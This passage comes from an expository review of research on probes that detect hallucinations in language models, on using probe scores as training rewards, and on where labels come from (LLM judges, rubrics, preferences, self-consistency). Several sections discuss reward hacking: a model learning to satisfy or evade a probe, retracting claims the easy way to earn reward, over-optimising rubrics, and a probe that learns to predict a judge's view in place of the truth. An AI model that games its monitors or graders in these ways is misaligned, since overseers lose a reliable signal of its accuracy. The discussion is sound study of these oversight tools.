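On long answers, the linear probe clearly beats semantic entropy, and it does as well on medical questions as on LongFact. The probe's AUROC is also similar across entity types such as dates, people and organizations. This suggests that the probe does more than flag the types of detail that models most often invent.

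Training on short answers doesn't fully replace training on long ones. Probes trained only on trivia answers, which are much easier to label, scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, regardless of how much trivia they were trained on. When probes trained on long answers were tested on trivia, the gap was under 0.05. A probe trained on short checkable answers will probably show a similar loss when it scores essays, even essays that contain only facts.

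The probes also worked when one model read an answer that another model had written. AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, and larger models made better detectors. So most of the information the probe uses is available to a knowledgeable model reading the finished text, even if it didn't write it. Asking a model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination worked far less well on long answers, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the model to answer that question helped only slightly.

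Even the best probes are too unreliable for medicine or law. With a threshold that flags 10% of the true entities, the LoRA probes catch about 70% of the hallucinated ones. In an answer with 40 true and 20 hallucinated entities, they would flag 4 of the true ones and 14 of the hallucinated ones, and miss the other 6.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model from answering short factual questions when any token scored above 0.5. Without the probe, Llama 70B attempted 761 of every 1,000 questions and got about 212 right. With the probe, it attempted 191 and got about 96 right. Wrong answers fell from about 549 to about 95, but the probe also blocked more than half of the right answers.

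### Do these probes also detect wrong mathematics?

The MATH results are the most interesting for open-ended reasoning, because solutions to math problems contain few names or dates. The researchers gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens and tested how well this predicted whether the final answer was right. The AUROC was 0.845 to 0.885, which suggests that the probes learned something broader than how to spot invented names.

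These results call for some caution because the probes were trained on trivia answers labeled right or wrong, as well as on labeled entities in long texts. The linear probe also did no better than semantic entropy on the smaller model.

Length could be inflating the scores as well, since wrong solutions tend to be longer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a stray high score, a 200-token solution would contain at least one 18% of the time, and an 800-token solution 55% of the time. But length can't be the whole explanation, because two simpler baselines based on the model's token probabilities also took the maximum over the solution, and neither did better than 0.782 on either model.

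As with most of the earlier probes, the comparison is between different problems, so problem difficulty may explain part of the result. Obeso and colleagues say only that the probes may have learned a broader signal, and that they didn't design the method to catch reasoning errors.

### Using probe scores to train a model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and used such probes to train a model to hallucinate less. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They call a behavior open-ended if nobody can verify it easily and automatically without a language model as judge, and if many different answers would be satisfactory. An overview of tenants' rights and advice on whether to sue both fit this definition. Their experiment covers only tasks like the overview, where an answer consists of claims that are each true or false.

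Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, wrote several answers to each of about 21,000 prompts from the collection that Obeso and colleagues had built. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted every falsifiable claim, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim was labeled "insufficient information". Of nearly 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported, and 12% were labeled "insufficient information".

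The system uses four probes on Gemma's hidden states:

| Probe | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is hallucinated | 0.94 |
| Retraction | Whether the model has properly withdrawn a false claim | 0.88 |
| Correction | Whether the model has replaced a false claim with a true one | 0.88 |

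The localization probe is a small four-layer network that processes a stretch of text, and the other probes learn which tokens of a passage to weight most, so none of them is a simple weighted sum.

When the classification probe gives a claim a score of at least 0.7, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it and to write a short continuation. For instance, after crediting Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, the model added that he had won 7. Gemini judged that only 15% of the original model's attempted corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing.

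The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive high rewards more likely. The reward for a correction or retraction was mainly the score from the matching probe, but the original Gemma also had to rate the reply as readable and specific. A reply that kept the claim received no reward. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and penalized the model for retracting too often.

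### Where the 58% comes from

In the main result, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 new prompts. It ran the monitoring probes and chose each correction or retraction from 32 candidates. The breakdown below uses averages over three runs.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, writing normally | 15.8 | 10 points |
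| Trained model, with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the hallucinations it fixed or retracted | 7.4 | 13 points |

The last step subtracts 3.1 resolved hallucinations per answer and adds 0.9 for true claims that the model wrongly changed or withdrew:

$$1-\frac{9.6 - 3.1 + 0.9}{17.5} \approx 0.58$$

Most of the improvement comes from inserting corrections into the text, and only the 10 points come from the model itself becoming more accurate. Correcting an early mistake prevents later claims from building on it, and having its own corrections in the text may make the model's later claims more careful. The answers also contain slightly fewer claims, 59 instead of 64, which accounts for a small part of the fall.

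The original model, without any training on probe scores, showed a fall of about 31% when the same probes monitored it and the system inserted its corrections. The trained model showed a fall of about 57%, so training added about 26 points. Both figures come from a single attempt at each correction or retraction. Choosing among 32 candidates raised the trained model's figure by only about one more point. The evidence for using the probes as monitors is therefore at least as strong as the evidence for using them as rewards.

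A retracted claim also stays in the answer. Of the hallucinations the probes caught, the trained model fixed 22%, retracted 36%, and failed to deal with the other 42%. A typical retraction is a note that the model isn't familiar with a paper it has just cited and that the reader should check the reference. This is better than leaving a false citation unmarked, but a reader would probably still count it as an error.

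### Accuracy and cost in use

The classification probe's AUROC of 0.94 applies to claims that Gemini had already marked out. In use, the localization probe has to find the claims first, and both probes read the hidden states of the trained model. Under these conditions, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.56, so 85% of the flagged claims were hallucinated, but the probes missed 44% of all hallucinations. When the system recorded the corrections without inserting them into the text, precision was 0.88 and recall 0.61.

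The probes were much better than Gemma at choosing among corrections and retractions. The untrained model wrote 256 candidates for each flagged claim. The system took the most common action and then picked the candidate with the highest score, either from a probe or from Gemma's own rating on a scale of 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues report a lead of nearly 15 percentage points for the probes, but their detailed results show success rates of 34.5% and 21.8%, a gap of about 13 points. The probes also had an advantage, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of grades from Gemini, while Gemma had no training as a grader. Comparing the probes with a text model trained on the same grades would be a stricter test of whether the hidden states matter.

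The probes also cost far less to run than Gemini. Scoring the first 300 training steps took about $3,818 in computing time, while Gemini's search fees would have been an estimated $344,064, roughly 90 times as much. The probe figure excludes the cost of the labels, for which Gemini graded nearly 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price of $35 per thousand requests, and assuming one charge per request, the labels cost about $58,000. With that included, the probes were still more than five times cheaper for a single training run, and later runs could reuse them.

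### The same grader at both ends

Gemini produced the labels for the probes and also counted the hallucinations at the end, with the same prompts and tools, so its mistakes could look like improvements. For example, Gemini might mark some true but obscure claims as unsupported because a search finds nothing about them. The probes would then learn to flag obscure claims, the trained model would learn to retract them, and Gemini would count each retraction as a success. The answers would lose true information while the measured number of hallucinations fell.

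Double-checking each claim reduces this risk, as does the separate label for insufficient information, which doesn't count as a hallucination. Prasad and colleagues also checked more than 500 examples by hand, using their own web searches, but they don't report a rate of agreement. In a blind comparison of whole answers, the trained model won 50.9% of the time, which suggests that quality didn't suffer, but Gemini was the judge there too.

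The tests with independent answer keys show little change. Accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.3% to 73.0%. These results make serious damage unlikely, but they don't confirm that the model became more factual. Obeso and colleagues at least tried a different grader, and the AUROC of their probes rose by about 0.01 when Claude Opus 4 relabeled 224 of their test answers. But the original grader was also a Claude model, so the two may share some weaknesses. Human graders would have been more convincing in both studies.

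The fall in hallucinations is probably real, since Gemini's searches do catch many plain errors. Its size is much less certain.

### Does the model learn to satisfy the probe?

A more general objection is that training on a probe's scores teaches a model to score well on the probe. In an online discussion, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, critics call this "the Most Forbidden Technique" because they think optimizing against a tool for understanding models eventually makes the tool useless. They are objecting to Goodfire's wider plan to guide training with such tools. One argues that the optimization pressure moves to the parts of the model that nobody understands.

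A model could learn to change its hidden states so that a probe scores false claims as true. The training setup removes this incentive by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text, so changes in the new model's hidden states can't raise the reward. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, argues that the new model can therefore only learn to write text that scores well.

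Prasad and colleagues also tested the reward probes on the trained model's own hidden states. They used the probes to choose among 32 candidate responses, this time without inserting the chosen one into the answer. About 55% of the chosen responses to real hallucinations succeeded, whether the probes used the trained model's hidden states or the original model's.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single response from the trained model, with no selection, already succeeded 52% of the time. Even a damaged probe might have given a similar total. Before training, the same selection had raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. After training, selection still raised the share of claims that the model fixed outright from 17% to 23%, though the vote between correcting and retracting may explain part of that increase.

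Freezing the probes doesn't stop a model from learning to write text that scores higher than it should. The best evidence that the model did more than this is that its success rate, graded by Gemini rather than the probes, rose from 17% to 52% during training. A model that had only learned to inflate its probe scores wouldn't have improved so much, unless it had also learned to exploit Gemini's errors.

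The model first learned to earn rewards the easy way, by retracting claims. After 60 of the 360 training steps, its success rate was already 53%, almost entirely from retractions, while outright fixes had fallen from 4% to 3%. The share of fixes grew to 17% only with further training, as the penalty discouraged too many retractions.

Training also reduced the share of true claims that the model kept after the probes had flagged them by mistake, from 37% to almost zero. This is unsurprising, since keeping a claim earned no reward. But the model had learned to give up a claim whenever the system challenged it. In one answer about contract law, it had used a hypothetical sculptor who refuses to finish a statue, and it then "corrected" the example by pointing out that no such sculptor was known. Essays and advice often use hypothetical cases, and a system that treats these as factual claims would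 make the writing worse.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends work of this kind. Its author worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe during training, which could produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards. The distinction seems fair, but Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still teach a model to evade their probes.

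### Ten true claims and a bad argument

Even a perfect claim checker would miss some of the worst faults in an essay. Suppose a model argues that the Reformation could not have happened without the printing press, and makes these ten claims:

1. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz in the 1450s.
2. His Bible appeared around 1455.
3. The church reformer Jan Hus was burned at the stake in Constance in 1415.
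4. Hus's followers later fought a series of wars in Bohemia.
5. Martin Luther was born in 1483.
6. Luther taught at the University of Wittenberg.
7. He wrote his Ninety-five Theses in 1517.
8. Printers in several cities soon reproduced them.
9. Pope Leo X excommunicated Luther in 1521.
10. Luther's German New Testament appeared in 1522.

The essay concludes, "The press came first and the Reformation followed, so without the press there could have been no Reformation." All ten claims are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because one event can come before another without being necessary for it. The third and fourth claims count against the conclusion, since they describe a large reform movement that arose before Gutenberg's press.

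A claim checker would give this essay ten out of ten. A second essay might use the same facts, misdate Luther's New Testament to 1523, and conclude more carefully that printing helped his ideas spread. It would get nine out of ten, although most teachers would prefer it.

The checker might also treat the conclusion as an eleventh claim and search for it. It would probably find historians on both sides, and its verdict would depend on which pages came up first. Even a reliable verdict would apply only to the conclusion, not to the inference from the ten facts. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) similarly distinguishes statements that conflict with facts about the world from statements that contradict the prompt or the text's own logic, and focuses on the first kind.

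The results on MATH don't show that a probe trained on claims would catch the bad step in the essay. In mathematics, an invalid step usually leads to a wrong number, which is a false statement the probe can detect. The essay contains no wrong name or date. Its only fault is that the claim after "so" doesn't follow from what comes before it. To label that fault, someone has to judge the argument, which a web search can't do.

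## Can AI judges, rubrics or human preferences supply the labels?

A person or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade another model's answer, can judge an essay's argument. Either grader can accept or reject an answer, score it on a rubric, or pick the better of two. A probe learns something different from each kind of label, and it learns the grader's mistakes from all of them.

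### Accepting or rejecting

The simplest labels are a judge's yes-or-no verdicts, which require little change to the procedure for mathematics. The verdict replaces the comparison with an answer key, and the probe's score estimates the probability that this judge would accept the answer. Prasad and colleagues did much the same for single claims, with a judge that could search the web.

A judge can grade each step of a memo instead of the whole, which can show where the memo went wrong. Ni and colleagues used such step grades to train a small network that detects wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions. Their step labels mostly matched those of human checkers. For each token, the network uses the model's attention weights on the previous one to three tokens and the logits of the most likely candidate tokens, so it isn't strictly a hidden-state probe. It was trained on about 32,000 solutions to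 10,800 mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1 labeled the steps in one version, and Qwen3-8B labeled its own steps in the other.

Ni and colleagues then ran the network, without retraining, on planning tasks and on questions about science and general knowledge. They compared it with process reward models, which are full language models trained to grade mathematical steps. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Even random scoring gets a larger area when more steps are wrong, so the numbers are best compared within a row.

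| Test | Random scores | Best process reward model | Network, labels from DeepSeek R1 | Network, labels from Qwen3-8B itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.524 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.735 |
| Planning meetings | 0.588 | 0.768 | 0.802 | 0.779 |
| Finding a time in calendars | 0.486 | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.779 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 0.116 | 0.390 | 0.395 | 0.394 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 0.125 | 0.518 | 0.361 | 0.404 |
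| Mathematics, average of three tests | 0.129 | 0.514 | 0.441 | 0.461 |

So a judge's verdicts on mathematics taught the network something that carried over to planning and, less evenly, to general questions. (The gain on StrategyQA may be smaller than it looks, because the paper elsewhere counts 19% of those steps as wrong, which doesn't fit a chance level of 0.116.)

DeepSeek R1 also labeled the steps in the tests, so a network trained on its labels could have scored well by learning its labeling quirks. The network trained on Qwen's labels didn't have this advantage, yet the two networks had nearly the same average scores outside mathematics, 0.617 and 0.618. This is fairly good evidence that shared quirks didn't produce the result.

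The practical gain was small. Ni and colleagues also had the model write five or ten complete answers to each question and used the network to choose one. Over the five tests outside mathematics, a single answer was right 43.3% of the time on average. The network's choice was right 47.1% of the time with DeepSeek's labels and 46.5% with Qwen's. Two methods that didn't use the network did about as well: choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 47.4%, and choosing the answer with the fewest steps gave 47.0%.

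Ni and colleagues present their method as one that needs no verifiable final answers, but the judges in their experiments always had a reference answer, and on StrategyQA the test judge also had the relevant facts. A judge grading an essay would have neither. Checking the judge by hand would also be slow. Ni and colleagues did the human checking themselves and often needed more than five minutes for one step of a proof or a plan. At that rate, 1,000 steps take over 80 hours.

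### Points on a rubric

A rubric breaks the judge's task into smaller questions. For advice on whether to sue a landlord, it might give three points for weighing the likely costs against the deposit, two for the deadline, two for the evidence the tenant needs, and one for mentioning mediation. Advice that covers everything except the deadline earns six of eight points, so its label is 0.75. Each question is easier to answer than "is this good advice?", but whoever wrote the rubric has already decided what good advice contains.

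Whoever writes the rubric also decides how to combine the points. A plain average lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. One of the writing benchmarks in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. A story with 9 for prose and 1 for plot then gets 4 instead of 5, while a story with 5 for both still gets 5. A probe trained on plain averages would learn to rank these two stories equally, while one trained on the benchmark's totals would learn to rank the second story higher.

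Motwani and colleagues used rubrics as rewards to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write better short stories. With a fixed rubric, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve. The stories also repeated phrases more often, and some contained stray characters mid-sentence. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Its performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall story quality began to decline after about 100.

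A rubric can therefore rank ordinary stories sensibly but fail on stories written to satisfy it. Using a probe only to score finished answers doesn't pressure the model to satisfy the probe. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers applies that pressure mildly, and using the probe's score as a reward applies it fully.

Rubric scores seem to work better when the criteria are close to matters of fact. Motwani and colleagues give two examples of criteria, "does the response list all side effects of any suggested treatment?" for health advice and "does the story have a clear plot structure?" for fiction. Their full method compares pairs of answers on one criterion at a time and gradually adds more criteria. When they replaced the comparisons with rubric scores, the improvement on HealthBench fell only from 14.6% to 13.4%, but in fiction the trained model's win rate against the original model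 fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. The tests may explain part of this difference, because HealthBench awards rubric points and the fiction test compares pairs of stories.

Rubric scores and direct comparisons can conflict even when the same judge produces both. Claude 4.5 Opus gave the fully trained model's stories an average of 40.0 rubric points out of 100, slightly below the original model's 40.8. But when it compared the two models' stories directly, it chose the trained model's 59.2% of the time.

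### Choosing the better of two answers

A preference label records only which of two answers to the same prompt a reader preferred. Researchers usually turn such labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a reader prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that the reader prefers A is 69%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. This pair adds 0.37 to the loss if the reader preferred A and 1.17 if the reader preferred B.

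Adding the same constant $c$ to both scores changes nothing, because

$$(s_A + c) - (s_B + c) = s_A - s_B$$

Scores of −3.8 and −4.6 fit the labels as well as 1.2 and 0.4, and the constant added to the scores can differ for every prompt. A probe can therefore learn from preference labels to rank answers to one prompt, but not to recognize whether the best one is good enough, as with the dangerous medical advice. The win rates that Motwani and colleagues used as rewards have the same limitation. If eight stories are compared with one another, their win rates average 50% whether all eight are superb or terrible.

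For some purposes this is an advantage. A linear probe scores an answer with hidden state $h$ as $w \cdot h + b$, so the difference between two scores is

$$s_A - s_B = w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$$

The constant $b$ cancels, and so does whatever the two hidden states have in common. That should include much of the information about how hard the question is, which Bulut found could account for most of a high AUROC. A probe trained on preferences therefore can't succeed just by recognizing easy questions. But setting a cutoff still requires some absolute verdicts, and a single cutoff works for all prompts only if their constants are similar.

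Probes can learn at least some preferences from hidden states. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, took the hidden state at the last token of each answer from a middle layer of a frozen model. They decomposed it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most directions. For each direction, they compared how often it was active in preferred and rejected answers. A direction active in 70% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones has a separation of 0.5. They kept the 128 directions most skewed toward preferred answers and the 128 most skewed toward rejected ones. They then measured how strongly each hidden state pointed along these directions and fed the 256 numbers to a small network.

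With Gemma-2-9B and about 1,000 labeled examples per task, this network predicted preferences more accurately than four fine-tuned reward models on questions about truthfulness. On two safety tasks, it beat most of them and came close to the best. It has 0.13 million adjustable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the others.

These preferences are unusually clear, since one answer in each truthfulness pair is true and the other false, and one answer in each safety pair is safer. Liu and colleagues didn't test preferences about style, originality or the strength of an argument. Their training loss uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores can indicate which of two answers is probably better, but not whether an answer is true or safe enough.

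A preference also hides its reasons. Suppose readers compare two stories on 13 equally weighted criteria and report one overall preference. If $\Delta_m$ is the difference in originality, $\beta$ is how sharply readers respond to differences, and $Z$ is the combined weighted difference on the other twelve criteria, then the probabilities of preferring the first story for its originality alone and overall are

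$$p_{\text{originality}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m), \qquad p_{\text{overall}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\tfrac{1}{13}\Delta_m + Z)\big)$$

Motwani and colleagues show that when both choices are close to even, an overall preference carries only $(1/13)^2$, or 1/169, as much information about originality as a direct question would. Someone who wants a probe for originality should therefore ask readers which story is more original.

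### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Suppose half the answers in a test set are good, and the judge mislabels a share $e$ of them at random. The AUROC compares an answer labeled good with one labeled bad. With probability $(1-e)^2$ both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair correctly at its true AUROC, $A$. With probability $e^2$ both are wrong, and the probe appears correct only when it is mistaken. In the remaining cases the two answers are really of the same kind, so the probe agrees with the labels half the time. Adding these up gives

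$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-e)^2 A + e^2(1-A) + e(1-e) = 0.5 + (1-2e)(A - 0.5)$$

If a probe's true AUROC is 0.84 and 15% of labels are wrong at random, its measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.34, or about 0.74. Even a perfect probe would measure only 0.85. Random errors make a probe look worse than it is, but a researcher who knows the error rate $e$ can correct the figure.

Random errors also do limited harm in training. Suppose an answer with a given hidden state is good with probability $q$, and each label is wrong with probability $e$. The label is then positive with probability $e + (1-2e)q$. With 15% errors, 0.9 becomes 0.78 and 0.2 becomes 0.29, so the probabilities move toward 0.5 but keep their order. The probe can still learn the right ranking, though it needs more examples.

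A judge's errors can also be systematic. In an invented example, a judge that favors long essays mislabels 15% of all essays, and the mislabeled ones are all either good and short or bad and long.

| Essays (100 of each kind) | Accepted by the judge | Score from a probe that matches the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 100 | 1.0 |
| Good and short | 70 | 0.7 |
| Bad and long | 30 | 0.3 |
| Bad and short | 0 | 0.0 |

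A probe that estimated quality perfectly and ignored length would have an AUROC of 0.85 on this judge's labels. The probe in the table, which has learned the judge's bias toward longer answers, would have an AUROC of 0.925. The biased probe would therefore score better in both training and testing, and more data would make it reproduce the bias more closely.

This probe still scores every good essay above every bad one, so the bias affects only comparisons between essays of the same quality. The problem is worse if the hidden states show length clearly and quality hardly at all. The probe might then learn only length and give long essays 0.65 and short ones 0.35. Its AUROC would be 0.65 on the judge's labels but 0.50, or chance, on true quality. The keyword labels in the study by Villuri and colleagues created an apparent signal in a similar way.

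### How often do judges agree with people about writing?

People sometimes disagree about which story is better, which limits how much agreement we can expect between a judge and human raters. Motwani and colleagues had three professionals with experience in creative writing compare 500 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story from the original model and one from the trained model. Two raters preferred the same story in 77% to 85% of pairs, depending on the two raters compared, and all three agreed on 70.8%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.55.

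The three people preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and AI judges gave similar totals on related sets of prompts. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model 73.9% of the time. On another, GPT-5.2 preferred it 69.3% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 59.2%. These totals are some evidence that the trained model writes better stories, but little evidence that the judges can supply good labels, because a probe learns from the individual labels. Two judges who each prefer the trained model in 70% of pairs would agree on only 58% of pairs if their choices were unrelated, and possibly on as few as 40%. The study doesn't report how often the AI judges and the people chose the same story.

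*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement story by story. Its benchmark has 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so random choice is right 25% of the time.

| Model | Preferred story chosen |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Grok-3 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM, the best existing reward model | 49.7% |
| QRM, the worst existing reward model | 14.9% |
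| StoryReward-Qwen, trained by Xia and colleagues | 75.0% |

Choosing the best of four stories is harder than choosing the better of two. To choose correctly 66% of the time, a judge would need to be right in about 87% of its comparisons between the preferred story and each of the other three, if those comparisons were independent. They aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

QRM scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it must systematically favor something that readers don't. One likely candidate is machine-written text. Xia and colleagues found that existing models did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the rejected ones were by language models. GPT-4o also did better when the stories differed in fluency (73.3%) than when they differed in coherence (63.4%).

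The benchmark may slightly overstate AI judges' accuracy, because its labels began as rankings from four other language models. People checked those rankings and made their own only when the models strongly disagreed. Someone checking a plausible ranking may accept it even if they would have chosen differently.

Preferences from professional writers were harder to match. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, collected more than 4,000 pairs of stories with preferences from screenwriters. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each pair twice, with the order of the stories reversed, and kept the pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs remained, roughly a third, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. A judge they trained on these pairs and further data agreed with people on 68% of comparisons.

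The error formula also applies to pairs, with $A$ as the share of pairs that the probe orders correctly. If a judge's labels are wrong 32% of the time at random, a probe that agrees with the screenwriters on 84% of pairs would appear to agree with the judge on only 62%. A 68% judge doesn't improve a choice between two answers very much either. Motwani and colleagues derive the expected gain over a random choice as

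$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\big]$$

where $|\Delta|$ is the difference in quality and $q$ is the probability of choosing the better answer. If two answers differ by 10 points on average and $q$ is always 0.68, the gain is 1.8 points. A perfect judge would gain 5.

Researchers can discard labels that look unreliable. Li and colleagues kept machine-made labels only if several judges agreed in both orders. Xia and colleagues instead sent a prompt to human annotators when the average rank correlation between the four models fell below 0.6. For four stories, two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbors have a correlation of 0.67, and two such swaps give 0.33, so this rule tolerates only small differences. Researchers can also estimate a judge's uncertainty from its hidden states. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains linear probes to do this and reports better calibration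 than asking judges how confident they are.

These filters mainly remove random errors. If all the judges favor long or machine-written stories, they will agree with one another with high confidence, whichever story they see first, and the filters will keep their biased labels.

### Does the probe learn to predict the judge?

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues more generally that training on human labels may produce a predictor of human opinion. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The people want to train a "reporter", a second program that uses the system's internal states to report whether the diamond is still there.

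People can provide training labels only for cases they understand. A reporter could fit those labels by translating what the system's internal states represent about the diamond, or by predicting what a person watching the camera would say. Both methods give the same answers whenever the camera shows the truth, so they fit those labels equally well. If some labels come from cases in which the camera fooled people, the reporter that predicts people's answers fits the data better, even though it would be useless in the cases where people need help.

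A probe trained on a judge's verdicts is in the same position, with the judge in place of the people at the camera. The judge that favors length is a small example, since the probe that copied its bias had the higher AUROC. The model's hidden states may already represent how convincing a text sounds, so a probe could predict what a judge would say even if a weighted sum can't work that out for itself. Sun and colleagues' probes failed on exactly those flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

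In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Belrose and colleagues (2023) suggest training a probe on easy cases, where the labels are reliable, and relying on it to generalize to hard ones. To test this, they fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name Bob. Linear probes trained on prompts without Bob usually still recovered the right answer when Bob was present. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

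This shows that a probe doesn't have to follow the model's stated answer, even on questions harder than any the probe was trained on. But the researchers had planted the errors in models that could otherwise answer the questions, and every question had a definite answer. If a model can't tell a good legal argument from a bad one, its hidden states don't contain that distinction for a probe to detect. The easy cases also have to separate quality from whatever else the judge responds to. If the good essays in the training data are all fluent and the bad ones all clumsy, a probe that detects only fluency will fit the labels perfectly.

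For essays, the easy cases could come from deliberately damaging good texts, for instance by reversing a conclusion and changing nothing else. The researcher already knows which version is worse, so nobody has to judge them. Xia and colleagues produced about 30,000 of their training pairs this way, by having a language model rewrite part of a human-written story, such as its ending. They checked only 20 samples to see whether the original was better, as they had assumed.

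Such pairs introduce a new cue, because a person wrote one text and a machine partly wrote the other. In early experiments, Xia and colleagues found that training on pairs of human and machine-written stories went quickly but produced a poor judge, probably because the two kinds of text are so easy to tell apart. For another 10,000 pairs, they therefore had language models write both stories and gave only one of the models the human author's continuation.

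## Can labels come from the model's own agreement with itself?

A probe trained on a judge's verdicts learns the judge's biases. Some researchers therefore replace verdicts on quality with labels based on how well a model's output agrees with more output from the same model. These labels need no answer key or expert, so they would cost little even for essays. What they would measure on an essay depends on what the method compares.

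### Repeated answers

A model that knows the capital of France will answer "Paris" every time, while a model that is guessing will give different cities. Semantic entropy measures this variation. The researcher samples several answers to one question, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the sum is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30, which is the maximum for ten samples.

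Sampling ten extra answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict the entropy from the hidden state of a single answer. For each training question, they recorded the hidden state for one answer, sampled ten more answers, and used another language model to group answers that implied each other. They then picked the threshold that best split the entropies into high and low, and trained the probe to predict which side a question fell on, without needing to know which answers were right.

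The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and did nearly as well from the hidden state just before the answer began. Kossen and colleagues also tested how well they predicted wrong answers, compared with probes trained on right-or-wrong labels. The two did about equally well on the kind of question used in training, but on new datasets the entropy probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics in its training data the model is good at. The improvement on new datasets is encouraging because correctness probes often transfer badly. But all four datasets contain factual questions, and the "long" answers were single sentences of about 100 characters.

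The grouping rule fails on essays because two essays almost never imply each other: each contains points that the other lacks. Ten essays on the causes of the Reformation would form ten groups and get the maximum entropy of 2.30, whether they were excellent or terrible, so the method would count variety as uncertainty. If the training data mixed essay prompts with factual questions, the probe could do well just by detecting essay prompts. Something similar seems to have happened with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions on which one probe did suspiciously well. Kossen and colleagues think the probe had learned to detect yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings.

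A looser rule could group answers by their recommendation alone. If six tell the tenant to sue, three tell her to settle and one suggests mediation, the entropy is again 0.90. This is useful because the tenant might get the opposite advice by asking again. But the entropy only measures how much the recommendations vary, and on a question that divides experienced lawyers, varied recommendations may be more reasonable than consistent ones. A stricter rule could compare single facts across the answers, as some earlier work does. That suits names and dates, but in tests by Obeso and colleagues, semantic entropy performed much worse on long answers than a probe trained on labeled entities.

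### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided sampling altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records a hidden state for each version and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" or all the "No" versions, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

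$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CCS}} = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

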